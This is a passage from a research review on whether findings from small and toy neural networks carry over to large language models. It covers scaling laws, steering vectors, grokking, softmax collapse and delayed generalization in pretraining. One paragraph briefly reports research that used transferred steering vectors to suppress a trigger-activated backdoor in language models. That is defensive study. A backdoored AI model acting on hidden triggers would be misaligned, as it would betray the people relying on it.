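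A single clear result in a toy network can also prove that something is possible. The Clock algorithm, for example, shows that ordinary training can produce a trigonometric method of addition that nobody programmed. The result gives researchers something specific to look for in large models, as work on small models did for induction heads, the leading success of this approach. It doesn't show how often large models use the method.

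### Evidence that results carry over between sizes

Researchers can learn about large models from small ones only if some findings hold at both sizes. Many have doubted this for scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and amount of training data. A common form is L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ, where p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers fit A, B, a and b to experiments. Earlier work found that laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

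Lourie and colleagues trace the problem mainly to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and still could not estimate one reliably with 16. A law appeared with 64 combinations but predicted larger models poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Different ways of counting parameters, which researchers had argued about for years, made little difference.

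Small models need this much searching because they are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Researchers who try only a few settings may wrongly conclude that a regularity doesn't exist at small sizes. The search also uses some of the compute that small models save, although 256 runs with 4 million parameters still take far less compute than one run with a billion.

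Extrapolating much further caused a different problem. When the team fitted the law to several independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it, because the estimates of E varied wildly. As p and d grow, the terms A/pᵃ and B/dᵇ shrink toward zero, so the predicted loss approaches E. The losses of small models are still far above E, so they provide little evidence about its value.

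The team then tested the approach on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a transformer should normalize its internal values before or after each main operation. Their experiments, with models of up to 134 million parameters, used as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion. Normalizing first was easier to tune and gave better results at the sizes they tried, in line with current practice. But when they let each design have its own value of E, the fitted curves predicted that normalizing afterwards would eventually give better results as models grew. They favored normalizing first partly because they trusted the curves more near the data. Since they already knew which answer the field had accepted, an open question would be a harder test.

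Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a policy that relies on a different kind of transfer. In *Position*, a paper from the company Martian, they argue that any lab that releases a frontier model should have to publish a small "analog" within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5% as many parameters, train on the same data, and also learn from the large model's outputs. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

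Their main evidence concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers computed a vector that suppressed a back door (bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They translated the vector for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the result with native vectors (those made for the larger models). Across seven behaviours, results with translated vectors were usually within 5 to 10% of those with native vectors.

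Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, offer a reason why this works. A language model represents every token as a vector, and the angles between these vectors are often similar across models from the same family. The team fitted a linear map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens, then used it to transfer steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The transferred vectors usually had effects similar to those of the larger model's own steering vectors.

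Upadhyay and colleagues overstate how general this resemblance was when they describe the token vectors as keeping almost the same arrangement from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found this for the output vectors, but the larger Llama models have separate input vectors, and these correlated poorly with those of other sizes. The Gemma 2 models also showed little similarity to one another. The gaps in size were also smaller than the proposal would require. A frontier model would be at least 20 times as large as its analog, whereas the Llama model with 8 billion parameters was at most eight times as large as the models that supplied its vectors. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours found only at frontier scale might not appear in an analog.

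### Small language models and toy models

These experiments all used language models, so their results do not show that findings from toy models carry over. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusions to experiments that keep the training data fixed, because models with the same loss have similar abilities only under that condition. Replacing ordinary text with an artificial task breaks it. The linear map of Lee and colleagues requires tens of thousands of tokens that are in both models' vocabularies, so nobody could fit it between a language model and a network whose whole vocabulary is the numbers from 0 to 96 and a few symbols.

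Google DeepMind's team advises against starting with either tiny language models or toy models, but the evidence for the two is quite different. Small language models learn from the same kind of data as large ones, and researchers have measured how well several findings carry over. Researchers have to check each effect found in a toy model separately. Networks with a few million parameters trained on simple children's stories are a possible compromise, since they produce real language but may be small enough to study thoroughly.

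Toy models may also make large models seem more neatly organized than they are. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue from interpretability findings that a large language model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. These can reinforce, duplicate or drown out one another, and a task may not depend on any single one. Researchers who find a toy network's circuit in a large model therefore cannot assume that it controls the answer. If they disable it and the answer stays the same, other mechanisms may have compensated.

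Even in a toy model, researchers can understand the finished circuit without understanding why training produced it. A co-author of the paper that reverse-engineered the modular-addition network later described several such gaps. The paper had linked generalization to smaller weights but did not explain well why the general solution has them. One suggestion, that weight decay favors more distributed solutions, was partly wrong. The paper also left out the effect of the training algorithm. Adam, a common training algorithm, changes weights by roughly fixed amounts, so networks with large weights change proportionally more slowly. This slower learning may have caused some effects that another team had attributed to large weights. The co-author wrote that small confusions like these often remain after good work on toy models, and was unsure whether they matter, or whether the grokking results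 themselves do.

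## The view that toy effects matter only as tests of general theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar, machine learning researchers at the University of Cambridge, reject both of the positions described above. They think researchers can keep studying grokking and similar effects, but should not treat each one as a puzzle that needs its own solution.

They discuss grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do equally well if trained alone. Their argument starts from the claim that people who build real systems rarely encounter the first two effects and have found no practical use for the third.

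The second premise concerns remedies. If an effect causes trouble in practice, such as the training instabilities that Wortsman and colleagues studied, even a narrow explanation is worth having because it may lead to a fix. If the effect causes no trouble, there is nothing to fix, and explaining it in isolation "may be no more useful than solving a puzzle".

The last premise is that research in this field gets its value from its eventual technical or social use, which may be far in the future. It follows that an explanation of grokking is worth having only if it improves a more general theory. This conclusion depends heavily on the factual premise, because if grokking turned out to affect large models in a way that mattered to their developers, a narrow explanation of it would become valuable too.

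### Narrow and broad explanations

The philosopher Karl Popper criticized scientists who rescue a theory by adding an assumption for each observation that doesn't fit. Jeffares and van der Schaar use the term "narrow ad hoc hypothesis" for an explanation that fits one effect closely but makes no reliable predictions outside the setting it was devised for. A "broad explanatory theory" concerns a general aspect of deep learning, and a surprising effect can refute or refine it. Their example is the traditional rule that models do worse on new data as they grow beyond a certain size. Double descent contradicts this rule, which matters because an engineer who believes the rule will stop enlarging a model at the first sign of overfitting.

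Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate every internal value, output and weight change, and so predict everything the network will do, without learning any general principle.

Jeffares and van der Schaar invented an absurd explanation to show how easily a narrow one can look impressive. They took a double descent experiment and a grokking experiment, rounded all the networks' weights to whole numbers, and counted the primes. In both experiments, the count closely tracked performance on the test data. They then proposed a mock theory that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data lead training to favor prime-valued weights.

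The count of primes stays low until the weights grow, simply because weights start close to zero and neither 0 nor 1 is prime. In the grokking run, the weights grew as test accuracy rose. In the double descent experiment, the larger networks also had more weights to count.

The prime count example is easier to judge than the cases that researchers disagree about, because the prime count is only correlated with performance. An experimenter could presumably change the weights slightly, so that they were no longer prime, without changing the results. That would refute the theory, whether or not it was useful. An explanation such as the Clock algorithm is harder to judge, because it is causally correct but may apply to very little. Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that placing an explanation between their two extremes involves some subjectivity.

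### How much attention the effects receive

Jeffares and van der Schaar measure how prominent these effects have become by counting citations and mentions in conference papers. By 5 June 2025, the three papers that introduced the effects had 7,272 citations on Google Scholar, all since 2019. At least one of the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket" appeared in 149 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, 132 at ICML 2024 and 108 at ICLR 2024, three of the field's main conferences.

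These figures show that the effects are well known, but they are a poor measure of how much work goes into them, because a passing mention counts as much as a whole study. Neel Nanda described the same problem in a review posted under Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the first write-up of the modular-addition work. The later conference paper had received over 100 citations in less than a year, but Nanda called a "decent chunk" of them "semi-fake" because the citing papers mentioned it only to show that the field existed.

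### Whether researchers can judge usefulness in advance

Jeffares and van der Schaar respond to the objection that some research is driven purely by curiosity. They say that this is uncommon in deep learning, where most researchers want their work to be useful eventually, and that they do not want to stop anyone from following personal interests. They also respond to the objection that many researchers already study these effects for their wider implications. They agree that some do, but think that many papers still explain a single effect without connecting it to anything broader.

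The remaining objection is that nobody can know in advance which theories will be useful. Defenders of the view reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one. Funding bodies try to pick the areas most likely to have practical impact, and researchers choose between questions all the time.

This is the weakest of Jeffares and van der Schaar's replies. The fact that funding bodies have to guess doesn't show that they guess well, and even an estimate that beats chance can be too poor to justify redirecting much research. Jeffares and van der Schaar offer no record of predictions compared with outcomes. Their own survey gives some reason for doubt, since it observes that much of the practical value of this research emerged as a by-product, which the researchers may not have been aiming at. Nanda similarly describes grokking as a great choice of subject, made "semi-accidentally".

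A more modest version of their advice still holds despite the objection. In their checklist, they ask researchers what an explanation predicts beyond the set-up in which it was developed. Researchers can often test such predictions within weeks, whereas practical benefits may take decades to appear. They also recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses before running an experiment. If researchers also registered the uses they expected, others could eventually check how accurate those forecasts were.

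The by-products they credit to grokking research provide a small test of this kind. They listed these by-products in 2025 as examples of the research's broader value, and later work has examined several of them.

### Numerical errors in softmax

The most concrete by-product is an explanation of why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to rounding errors.

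Let m be the right answer's margin, meaning its score before softmax minus the logarithm of the sum of the other scores' exponentials. The usual loss is then log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient on the right answer's score has size e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Both shrink as the network becomes more confident, but neither should reach zero. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, and training stops raising the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

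Margins grow so large because once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by the same factor, which changes none of its answers. In many networks, training can do this by enlarging the weights. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorization, the weight changes pointed largely in the direction that only scales the scores. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights, which would explain why it so reliably produces grokking.

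They tested the diagnosis on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With few training examples, the network never got beyond chance on new sums. With more, its test accuracy began to rise but stopped rising when softmax collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic. The network grokked when they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, a variant they call StableMax. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each weight change that pointed along the existing weights. This method, called ⊥Grad, produced generalization with almost no delay.

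The StableMax runs also showed that grokking can occur without shrinking weights. Researchers had often associated the two, based on experiments with weight decay, but in these runs the weights grew substantially while the network generalized.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, Google DeepMind, 2026) has since offered a simpler remedy, which keeps the ordinary softmax but rearranges the calculation so that the tiny term is not lost when the computer adds it to 1. On addition modulo 31 in 32-bit arithmetic, this raised average test accuracy from 94.3% to 100%. The paper also explains that default settings cause trouble because, with weight decay, the margin levels off near log(1/ε), where ε is the tiny constant in AdamW. The default ε gives a margin of about 18.4, just past the point where 32-bit arithmetic fails.

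Prieto and colleagues tested both of their methods on more realistic tasks. The first three rows below give the accuracy of an image classifier. The last row gives how often GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had the right token among its top five predictions.

| Data | Ordinary softmax | StableMax | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.0% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
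| ImageNet-1k | 69.3% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| WikiText-103 | 60.5% | 51.9% | 59.6% |

StableMax and ⊥Grad were designed to test an explanation of grokking, and they mostly failed as general improvements to training. StableMax made little difference on the two smaller image datasets and did clearly worse on ImageNet and on text. ⊥Grad helped only on CIFAR-100.

Researchers have nevertheless used StableMax outside grokking research. *Less is More* (2025) presents the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle solver with 7 million parameters that got 45% of the tasks right on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual reasoning. It was trained with StableMax "for improved stability", as was its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) proposes variants of StableMax that follow the exponential more closely, in the hope of combining its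 stability with softmax's accuracy. But these puzzle solvers are tiny, and their training resembles a grokking experiment. For Sudoku, the Tiny Recursive Model made 60,000 passes over 1,000 puzzles and shuffled versions of them, with strong weight decay.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence about language models in *Grokking or Glitching?*. They trained a model with 110 million parameters on web text, without weight decay, and found softmax collapse there too. At each step, about 4,000 of 130,000 tokens had a loss of exactly zero. Many were in highly predictable contexts, such as the web address "example.org".

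In small image classifiers, Liu and colleagues had found that these rounding errors made the scores grow abnormally, and that more precise arithmetic reduced this growth. In the language model, more precise arithmetic made the scores larger. After 100,000 steps, the average score was 183 when they computed the loss in 32-bit arithmetic and 498 in 64-bit. They think the results differ because some tokens are far more common than others. In their view, this imbalance makes the scores grow even without rounding errors, and the errors happen to counteract that growth.

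So the error exists in at least one language model, but nobody has shown that correcting it improves such a model. A margin of 16.6 means that the model gives the wrong tokens a combined probability of about one in 16 million. Barron and colleagues acknowledge that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

The diagnosis has been more clearly useful to people who study grokking. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes a network, with its weights held unusually large, that grokked after about 25,000 steps in 32-bit arithmetic, while the same set-up in 64-bit arithmetic had not grokked after 60,000. The researchers concluded that rounding errors had produced a spurious transition and left the run out of their analysis.

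### When to stop training

Jeffares and van der Schaar also credit grokking with raising doubts about the normal rule of stopping a training run when held-out performance stops improving. They cite evidence that performance on data unlike the training data can keep improving after that point, as can adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to small input changes designed to make it fail. They attribute the robustness finding to Prieto and colleagues, who were citing a 2024 paper by Humayun and colleagues.

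That finding has not held up well. Humayun and colleagues trained image classifiers far past the usual stopping point and saw their resistance to attack suddenly increase, which they described as a form of grokking. In *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the effect with help from the original team, but when they attacked the same networks with stronger methods, much of the apparent robustness disappeared.

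The original attack uses the gradient of the loss to find the change in the input that increases the loss most. After very long training, softmax collapse makes this gradient uninformative, so the attack fails even though the network is still vulnerable. Van den Beemt and colleagues therefore rescaled the network's scores before calculating the gradient, and the attack worked far better. When they used 64-bit arithmetic to train a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the delayed robustness never appeared.

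They found a second cause in networks trained with a different loss, squared error. Adam divides each weight change by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so once long training has made the gradients tiny, the changes can become far too large. The loss became unstable, and many neurons permanently stopped responding to any training image. A version of Adam that limits this scaling prevented both problems, and the delayed robustness also disappeared.

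Some of the robustness may be real, since digit classifiers that had gone through unstable training still resisted the stronger attacks slightly, perhaps because losing neurons had left them effectively smaller. But in larger classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the stronger attacks succeeded on almost every image.

One by-product of grokking research thus helped to discredit another. This case is also evidence against the idea that researchers can reliably judge usefulness, since Jeffares and van der Schaar judged this finding after its publication, which should be easier than judging it in advance. They name no developer who trains for longer because of grokking. Van den Beemt and colleagues instead draw the practical lesson that very long training with common methods risks instability.

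### Progress measures and Nanda's review

The remaining by-product is the internal progress measure, a quantity calculated from a network's internals that improves steadily while test accuracy seems stuck. One such measure from the modular-addition work is the increase in loss when a component of the general algorithm is removed from the network. This increase grew smoothly over training and was already growing before the network could do sums it had not been trained on. The network was gradually building the general solution while it still relied on memorized answers.

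Jeffares and van der Schaar conclude more generally that a sudden jump in performance is a reason to look for a better measure. But this measure requires knowing the algorithm first, and nobody knows the algorithms behind most abilities of a large model. Jeffares and van der Schaar list follow-up studies on how networks learn, but give no example of a team using such a measure to manage a real training run. They also note that part of the jump comes from plotting accuracy, and that ordinary loss curves, which anyone can plot without understanding the network, look less dramatic.

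*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presented its result as a demonstration that researchers can fully reverse-engineer a trained network, and that doing so "can be invaluable" for understanding how training works. In a later review, Nanda described becoming very proud of the work after a period of insecurity about it. Nanda considered its main contribution to be proof that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network, even though some details of the network remained unexplained. Nanda found the algorithm itself and the account of grokking "much less interesting", and thought other people paid them too much attention.

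Nanda gave several reasons. The techniques were specific to modular addition and "not very useful on real models". People underestimated how much harder it is to interpret even a one-layer language model. And grokking was "fragile", appearing only when the settings were just right and the network saw the same data repeatedly. A network generalizes immediately if it has slightly more data and only memorizes if it has slightly less.

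*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports an extreme form of this sensitivity in networks with about 12,000 parameters. The researchers repeated runs with the same data, starting weights and order of examples. They changed only the number of processor threads, which affects how the computer rounds sums. In one pair of runs the best accuracy fell from 80% to zero, and in another it rose from 25% to 100%.

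Nanda's assessment only partly fits the scheme of Jeffares and van der Schaar. A proof that reverse-engineering is possible challenges the general belief that trained networks are too tangled for anyone to understand, and in that respect it resembles their broad theories. But much of its value was in persuading people. Several later papers built on it, and at least one researcher whom Nanda supervised entered the field because of it. None of this required grokking to occur, or its explanation to apply, anywhere else.

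Repeating such a proof also tends to bring less benefit. Nanda doubted there was much more to gain from showing that researchers can reverse-engineer networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and had moved on to language models. But Nanda hoped the specific result would also help explain how language models add numbers.

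## Does delayed generalization occur when language models are pretrained?

Several teams have reported delayed generalization during pretraining, but nobody has found the full pattern of the division run, in which a network got nearly all its training equations right but did little better than chance on the others until very late. Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote in 2025 that searches for standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. The more positive reports adapt the definition of grokking to pretraining, so each result depends on what the researchers counted as fitting the training data and as generalizing.

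### GPT-3 and multiplication

An early attempt used fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on multiplication problems with numbers of up to four digits, leaving out the largest combinations. They tested whether training far past the point where accuracy levelled off would teach the model to multiply longer numbers. One model learned from questions and answers alone for 420,000 steps (60 passes over the data, costing $50,000). Another learned from worked solutions for 30,000 steps (40 passes, costing $40,000). Neither improved on problems larger than those in its training set.

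The test was harder than the one in the original experiment. Power and colleagues held back cells of the same table, whereas Dziri and colleagues looked for improvement on problem sizes missing from the training set. GPT-3 was already almost perfect on new problems of familiar sizes, so it had little room to improve there. It had also trained on about 80% of all the problems of those sizes, and in the toy experiments large training sets shortened the delay.

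Dziri and colleagues suspected that multiplication was too hard for the model to represent in a well-structured way, and said that even if much longer training eventually worked, it would be too inefficient to be useful. Their result is good evidence that extra fine-tuning did not teach GPT-3 a general method of multiplication, but it is weak evidence about grokking in the original sense and does not concern pretraining.

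### New definitions for pretraining

Power and colleagues compared accuracy on the two halves of a single table. Researchers who study pretraining have replaced one or both of these accuracies with other measures.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, compared a model's overall training loss with its accuracy on an artificial copying test. Li and colleagues compared the loss on individual passages of training text with accuracy on benchmark questions about similar subjects. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, compared grammar questions whose key phrase had appeared in the training text with those whose key phrase had not.

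The original result was easy to interpret because both sets of cases tested the same skill, and only Muckatira and colleagues kept that feature. If the two sets test different skills, a delay may only mean that one skill is harder than the other. The new definitions also do not require the model to have memorized anything in the ordinary sense of being able to reproduce it.

### Delays after the loss levels off

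Lv and colleagues trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. At regular intervals they showed it 50 strings of random tokens, repeated the beginning of one, and checked whether the model continued with the rest. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

Lv and colleagues found further similarities to grokking. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, brought the rise in accuracy forward to 10 billion tokens, and both dropout and weight decay improved the final accuracy. Models trained with three different batch sizes all learned to copy after roughly 38,000 updates, although they had processed very different amounts of text by then. The team saw this as another sign of grokking, citing work in which the amount of data did not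 affect how fast small transformers generalized. The resemblance is loose, because in Power and colleagues' experiments, the time to generalize depended strongly on how much of the table was in the training set.

The main weakness is that a flat training loss does not show that the model had already learned to copy on its training text, because ordinary text seldom requires finding one random string among fifty. In response to reviewers, Lv and colleagues measured how much better the model predicted tokens late in a passage than tokens near its beginning, a common measure of how well a model uses context. This score levelled off after about 4,000 steps, long before performance on the copying test improved. This is better evidence than the overall loss, but context also helps prediction in other ways, such as by revealing the topic, so the score could stop improving while exact copying was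 still poor.

Li and colleagues studied a much larger model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters. They took ten checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 1.1 million and drew 10,000 passages of pretraining text from each of four domains, namely mathematics, code, common-sense knowledge and organic chemistry. They counted a passage as memorized from step t if it met two conditions at that checkpoint and all later ones:

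- its average loss per token was at or below a threshold ε
- its loss was within 0.05 of its value at the final checkpoint.

They chose ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the final checkpoint. They measured generalization with benchmark questions from the same domains, excluding the 10% that the model was most likely to have seen in training. A model that has only been pretrained follows instructions poorly, so before testing each checkpoint, they instruction-tuned it with three passes over a set of sample requests and answers.

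Li and colleagues did not find grokking across the whole training set. The model reached a stable loss on different passages at different times, and it never suddenly began answering most benchmark questions correctly at once. They concluded that this "global" grokking "cannot be found in LLM pretraining".

They then looked for smaller, local delays. They grouped passages by the checkpoint at which the model had memorized them, and questions by the checkpoint from which it answered them consistently. They converted the texts into vectors that reflect their meaning and used a matching algorithm to pair each group of passages with a different group of questions, maximizing the total similarity. The conference version of the paper, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), gives four pairs for mathematics.

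| Passages memorized from step | Questions consistently right from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart, so the first delay, a single interval, is the shortest this method can detect. Li and colleagues interpret the growing delays to mean that the model takes longer to generalize from harder material.

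### What "memorized" means for text seen once

OLMoE went through its training text roughly once, and by step 5,000 it had read less than half a percent of what it would read by step 1.1 million. So unless the sample was very unusual, nearly all the passages it had "memorized" by step 5,000 were ones it had not yet read. Li and colleagues attribute such early low losses to the model combining what it has learned elsewhere, and they accept that earlier studies might have called this generalization.

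A model can also meet the loss threshold, ε, with far from perfect recall. To check whether the choice of threshold mattered, the team tried values between 1.5 and 2.0 on the chemistry text. At a loss of 1.5, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens is about 22%, and at a loss of 2.0 it is about 14%.

Li and colleagues therefore use "memorization" for something closer to reasonably good prediction of ordinary text, most of it new to the model. The delay they report is between two kinds of generalization. OLMoE could predict some mathematical prose well before it could solve problems on similar subjects. This is less surprising than grokking, because knowing notation and stock phrases helps a model predict the next word of a mathematical page but is not enough to solve a problem.

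Muckatira and colleagues make the related criticism that the definition relies on training loss alone, without a validation set. One remedy would be to compare the model's loss on passages it had already been trained on with its loss on similar passages it had not. If the first were much lower, the model would have memorized something specific to those passages. Researchers could then measure how long the difference lasted.

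### How grouping and matching affect the delay

The graphs of the matched pairs look very much like the well-known graph of grokking, with a flat loss curve followed much later by a jump in accuracy. The grouping produces both shapes. Because the loss on every passage in a group stays close to its final value from a given checkpoint on, the group's loss curve must be nearly flat from there. A group's accuracy must jump at the checkpoint where all its questions become consistently right. The same shapes would appear even if the passages were unrelated to the questions.

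Only the length of the delay depends on the matching. If each checkpoint has one group of passages and one group of questions, a complete one-to-one matching uses the same list of steps on both sides, so the delays must average exactly zero. Long delays for some groups have to be offset by other groups in which the model answered the questions before it had "memorized" the matching passages.

Li and colleagues reasonably concentrated on passages memorized early, which left more checkpoints after memorization to observe, but this choice makes positive delays more likely. Randomly matching the four earliest groups of passages with four of ten groups of questions would make all four delays positive about a quarter of the time. Delays that lengthen steadily would occur by chance less often, but four pairs from one domain of one model are not much evidence. Li and colleagues tested their internal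 measures with several controls but did not report how long the delays would be with shuffled pairs.

Muckatira and colleagues object that instruction tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the observed changes. The objection is particularly strong for mathematics, where the tuning data were themselves mathematical problems with solutions, so a later checkpoint might score higher because it learned more from the same tuning. For common-sense questions, Li and colleagues repeated the tuning with twice the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights the tuning adds, and got similar correlations between their internal measures and accuracy. This shows that doubling the rank made little difference, but not what would have happened without tuning.

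### Expert pathways

Li and colleagues also looked for an internal change that might explain the delays. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Researchers can therefore record the route a passage takes through the model.

For each passage, the team listed the most heavily used experts in every layer until they accounted for 70% of the routing weight. It then calculated the edit distance between the lists for two passages, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. A second measure, pathway consistency, compares the mix of experts in each layer with the mix in the next for a single passage.

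Early in training, most passages took nearly the same route. The routes then diverged, but became more alike again after the loss on a group of passages had settled. This convergence was strongest in the early layers, while in the last layer the routes kept diverging. Pathway consistency also improved after the loss had settled. The team interprets this as the model continuing to find structure that passages share, even when this no longer lowers their loss.

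Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy in the four domains, with coefficients between −0.93 and −0.98 for edit distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. Training loss was a much less reliable indicator of accuracy. A general drift in the router does not explain the change, because the routes for mathematics and code did not steadily converge. How evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in edit distance.

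The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They come from at most ten checkpoints, and the team left out those before accuracy began its sustained rise. Over so few points, any quantity that steadily rises or falls will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. Nobody altered the routes to see whether accuracy would change.

A second experiment dealt with part of the problem. Li and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens and tested it without instruction tuning. The routes changed in the same way and again correlated with benchmark accuracy. The changes in routing therefore do not depend on the tuning or on one model. But the team did not repeat the comparison of matched passages and questions with the small model, so this experiment does not strengthen the evidence for the delays.

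### Grammar questions split by exposure

Muckatira and colleagues built a test much closer to the original design. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would yield 50%.

For each pair, they identified a critical phrase, the shortest stretch of text that contains both the difference and the context needed to judge it. Here the phrases are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". If either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, the pair went into the exposed group, which stood in for a training set. All other pairs went into the unexposed group, which stood in for a validation set.

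The team trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text, for 2,000 steps (about 200 million tokens), saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They defined the lag as the number of steps between when the exposed group first reached 80% accuracy and when the unexposed group did. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

The team randomly divided each set of pairs 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, to test whether arbitrary groups would show similar lags. The team counted a lag as significant if fewer than 5% of the random divisions produced one at least as long.

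| Grammatical phenomenon | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 1 | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement, set 2 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 1 | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject–verb agreement, set 2 | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
| "There is" constructions | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

The second set on subject–verb agreement is missing a run because accuracy on the unexposed group never reached 80%. These six sets are the ones the team kept from BLiMP's 67. It excluded 19 because the models learned them too early and 27 because accuracy never reached 80%. It excluded others because the critical phrase would have been a whole sentence or because the exposed group had too few pairs.

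The last filter removed four sets in which the unexposed group stayed below 80%, including one in which it never got above 54%. None of the filters required the exposed group to improve first, so they did not guarantee a lag. But they restrict the finding to cases in which the model generalized within 2,000 steps. Nobody knows whether it would eventually have generalized on the excluded sets.

The lags are also short compared with grokking. For irregular past participles, the unexposed pairs reached 80% accuracy at about step 1,000, roughly twice as late as the exposed pairs. In the division run, the factor was about a thousand. Muckatira and colleagues also tracked how strongly the model preferred the grammatical sentence. For most phenomena, this preference rose gradually over the same period as accuracy. In a few attention heads, the word being judged also came to draw much more on the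 earlier word that determines its form, though different heads did this for different phenomena.

### Word frequency as an explanation

The random divisions rule out group size as the cause of the lags, but not a difference in difficulty between the groups. A phrase made of common words is more likely to appear in 200 million tokens of web text than a phrase made of rare ones. The model also learns common words sooner, because they appear more often in all kinds of sentences. It could therefore do better on the exposed pairs at first even if it had learned nothing from the exact phrases. A random division spreads common and rare words evenly over both groups, so it cannot test whether this difference caused the lags.

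Two details of the design make this explanation more plausible. The team counted a pair as exposed if its phrase appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have judged some pairs correctly before their phrases appeared. The team also counted a pair as exposed if only the phrase from the ungrammatical sentence had appeared, so some exposures gave the model no direct example of the right form. For example, "student perform" is wrong in "the student perform" but fine in "did the student perform".

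Muckatira and colleagues cite a study by Ruzzetti and others, which found that the popularity of words has only a small effect on grammatical tasks in fully trained models. That result fits their observation that the gap between the groups narrows during training, but word popularity could still have a large effect early on, when Muckatira and colleagues measured the lags. A stronger test would match exposed and unexposed pairs for word frequency. It would be better still to remove a random selection of phrases from the training text and retrain the model, so that only exposure differed.

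The team notes that the model may have encountered the grammatical rule behind an "unexposed" example in many other sentences. Power and colleagues' network had also encountered the rule of division in its training equations, so this alone does not invalidate the comparison. But they chose cells at random, which made the two halves of the table equally difficult, whereas exposure in natural text is not random.

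### What small language models show about scale

The lags appeared at all three model sizes, but they are poor evidence about large models. On most phenomena, the 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on the unexposed pairs earlier than the 130-million-parameter model did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a smaller model to find general patterns sooner. However, they trained the largest model with half the learning rate of the other two, which could also have slowed it.

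The experiment also covers only what would be the very beginning of a normal pretraining run. At its average pace, Olmo 3's smaller model read 200 million tokens in a few dozen steps. If a model of that size learned agreement equally early, the usual checkpoints would be too far apart to reveal a lag. Researchers would have to save checkpoints far more often at the start of training.

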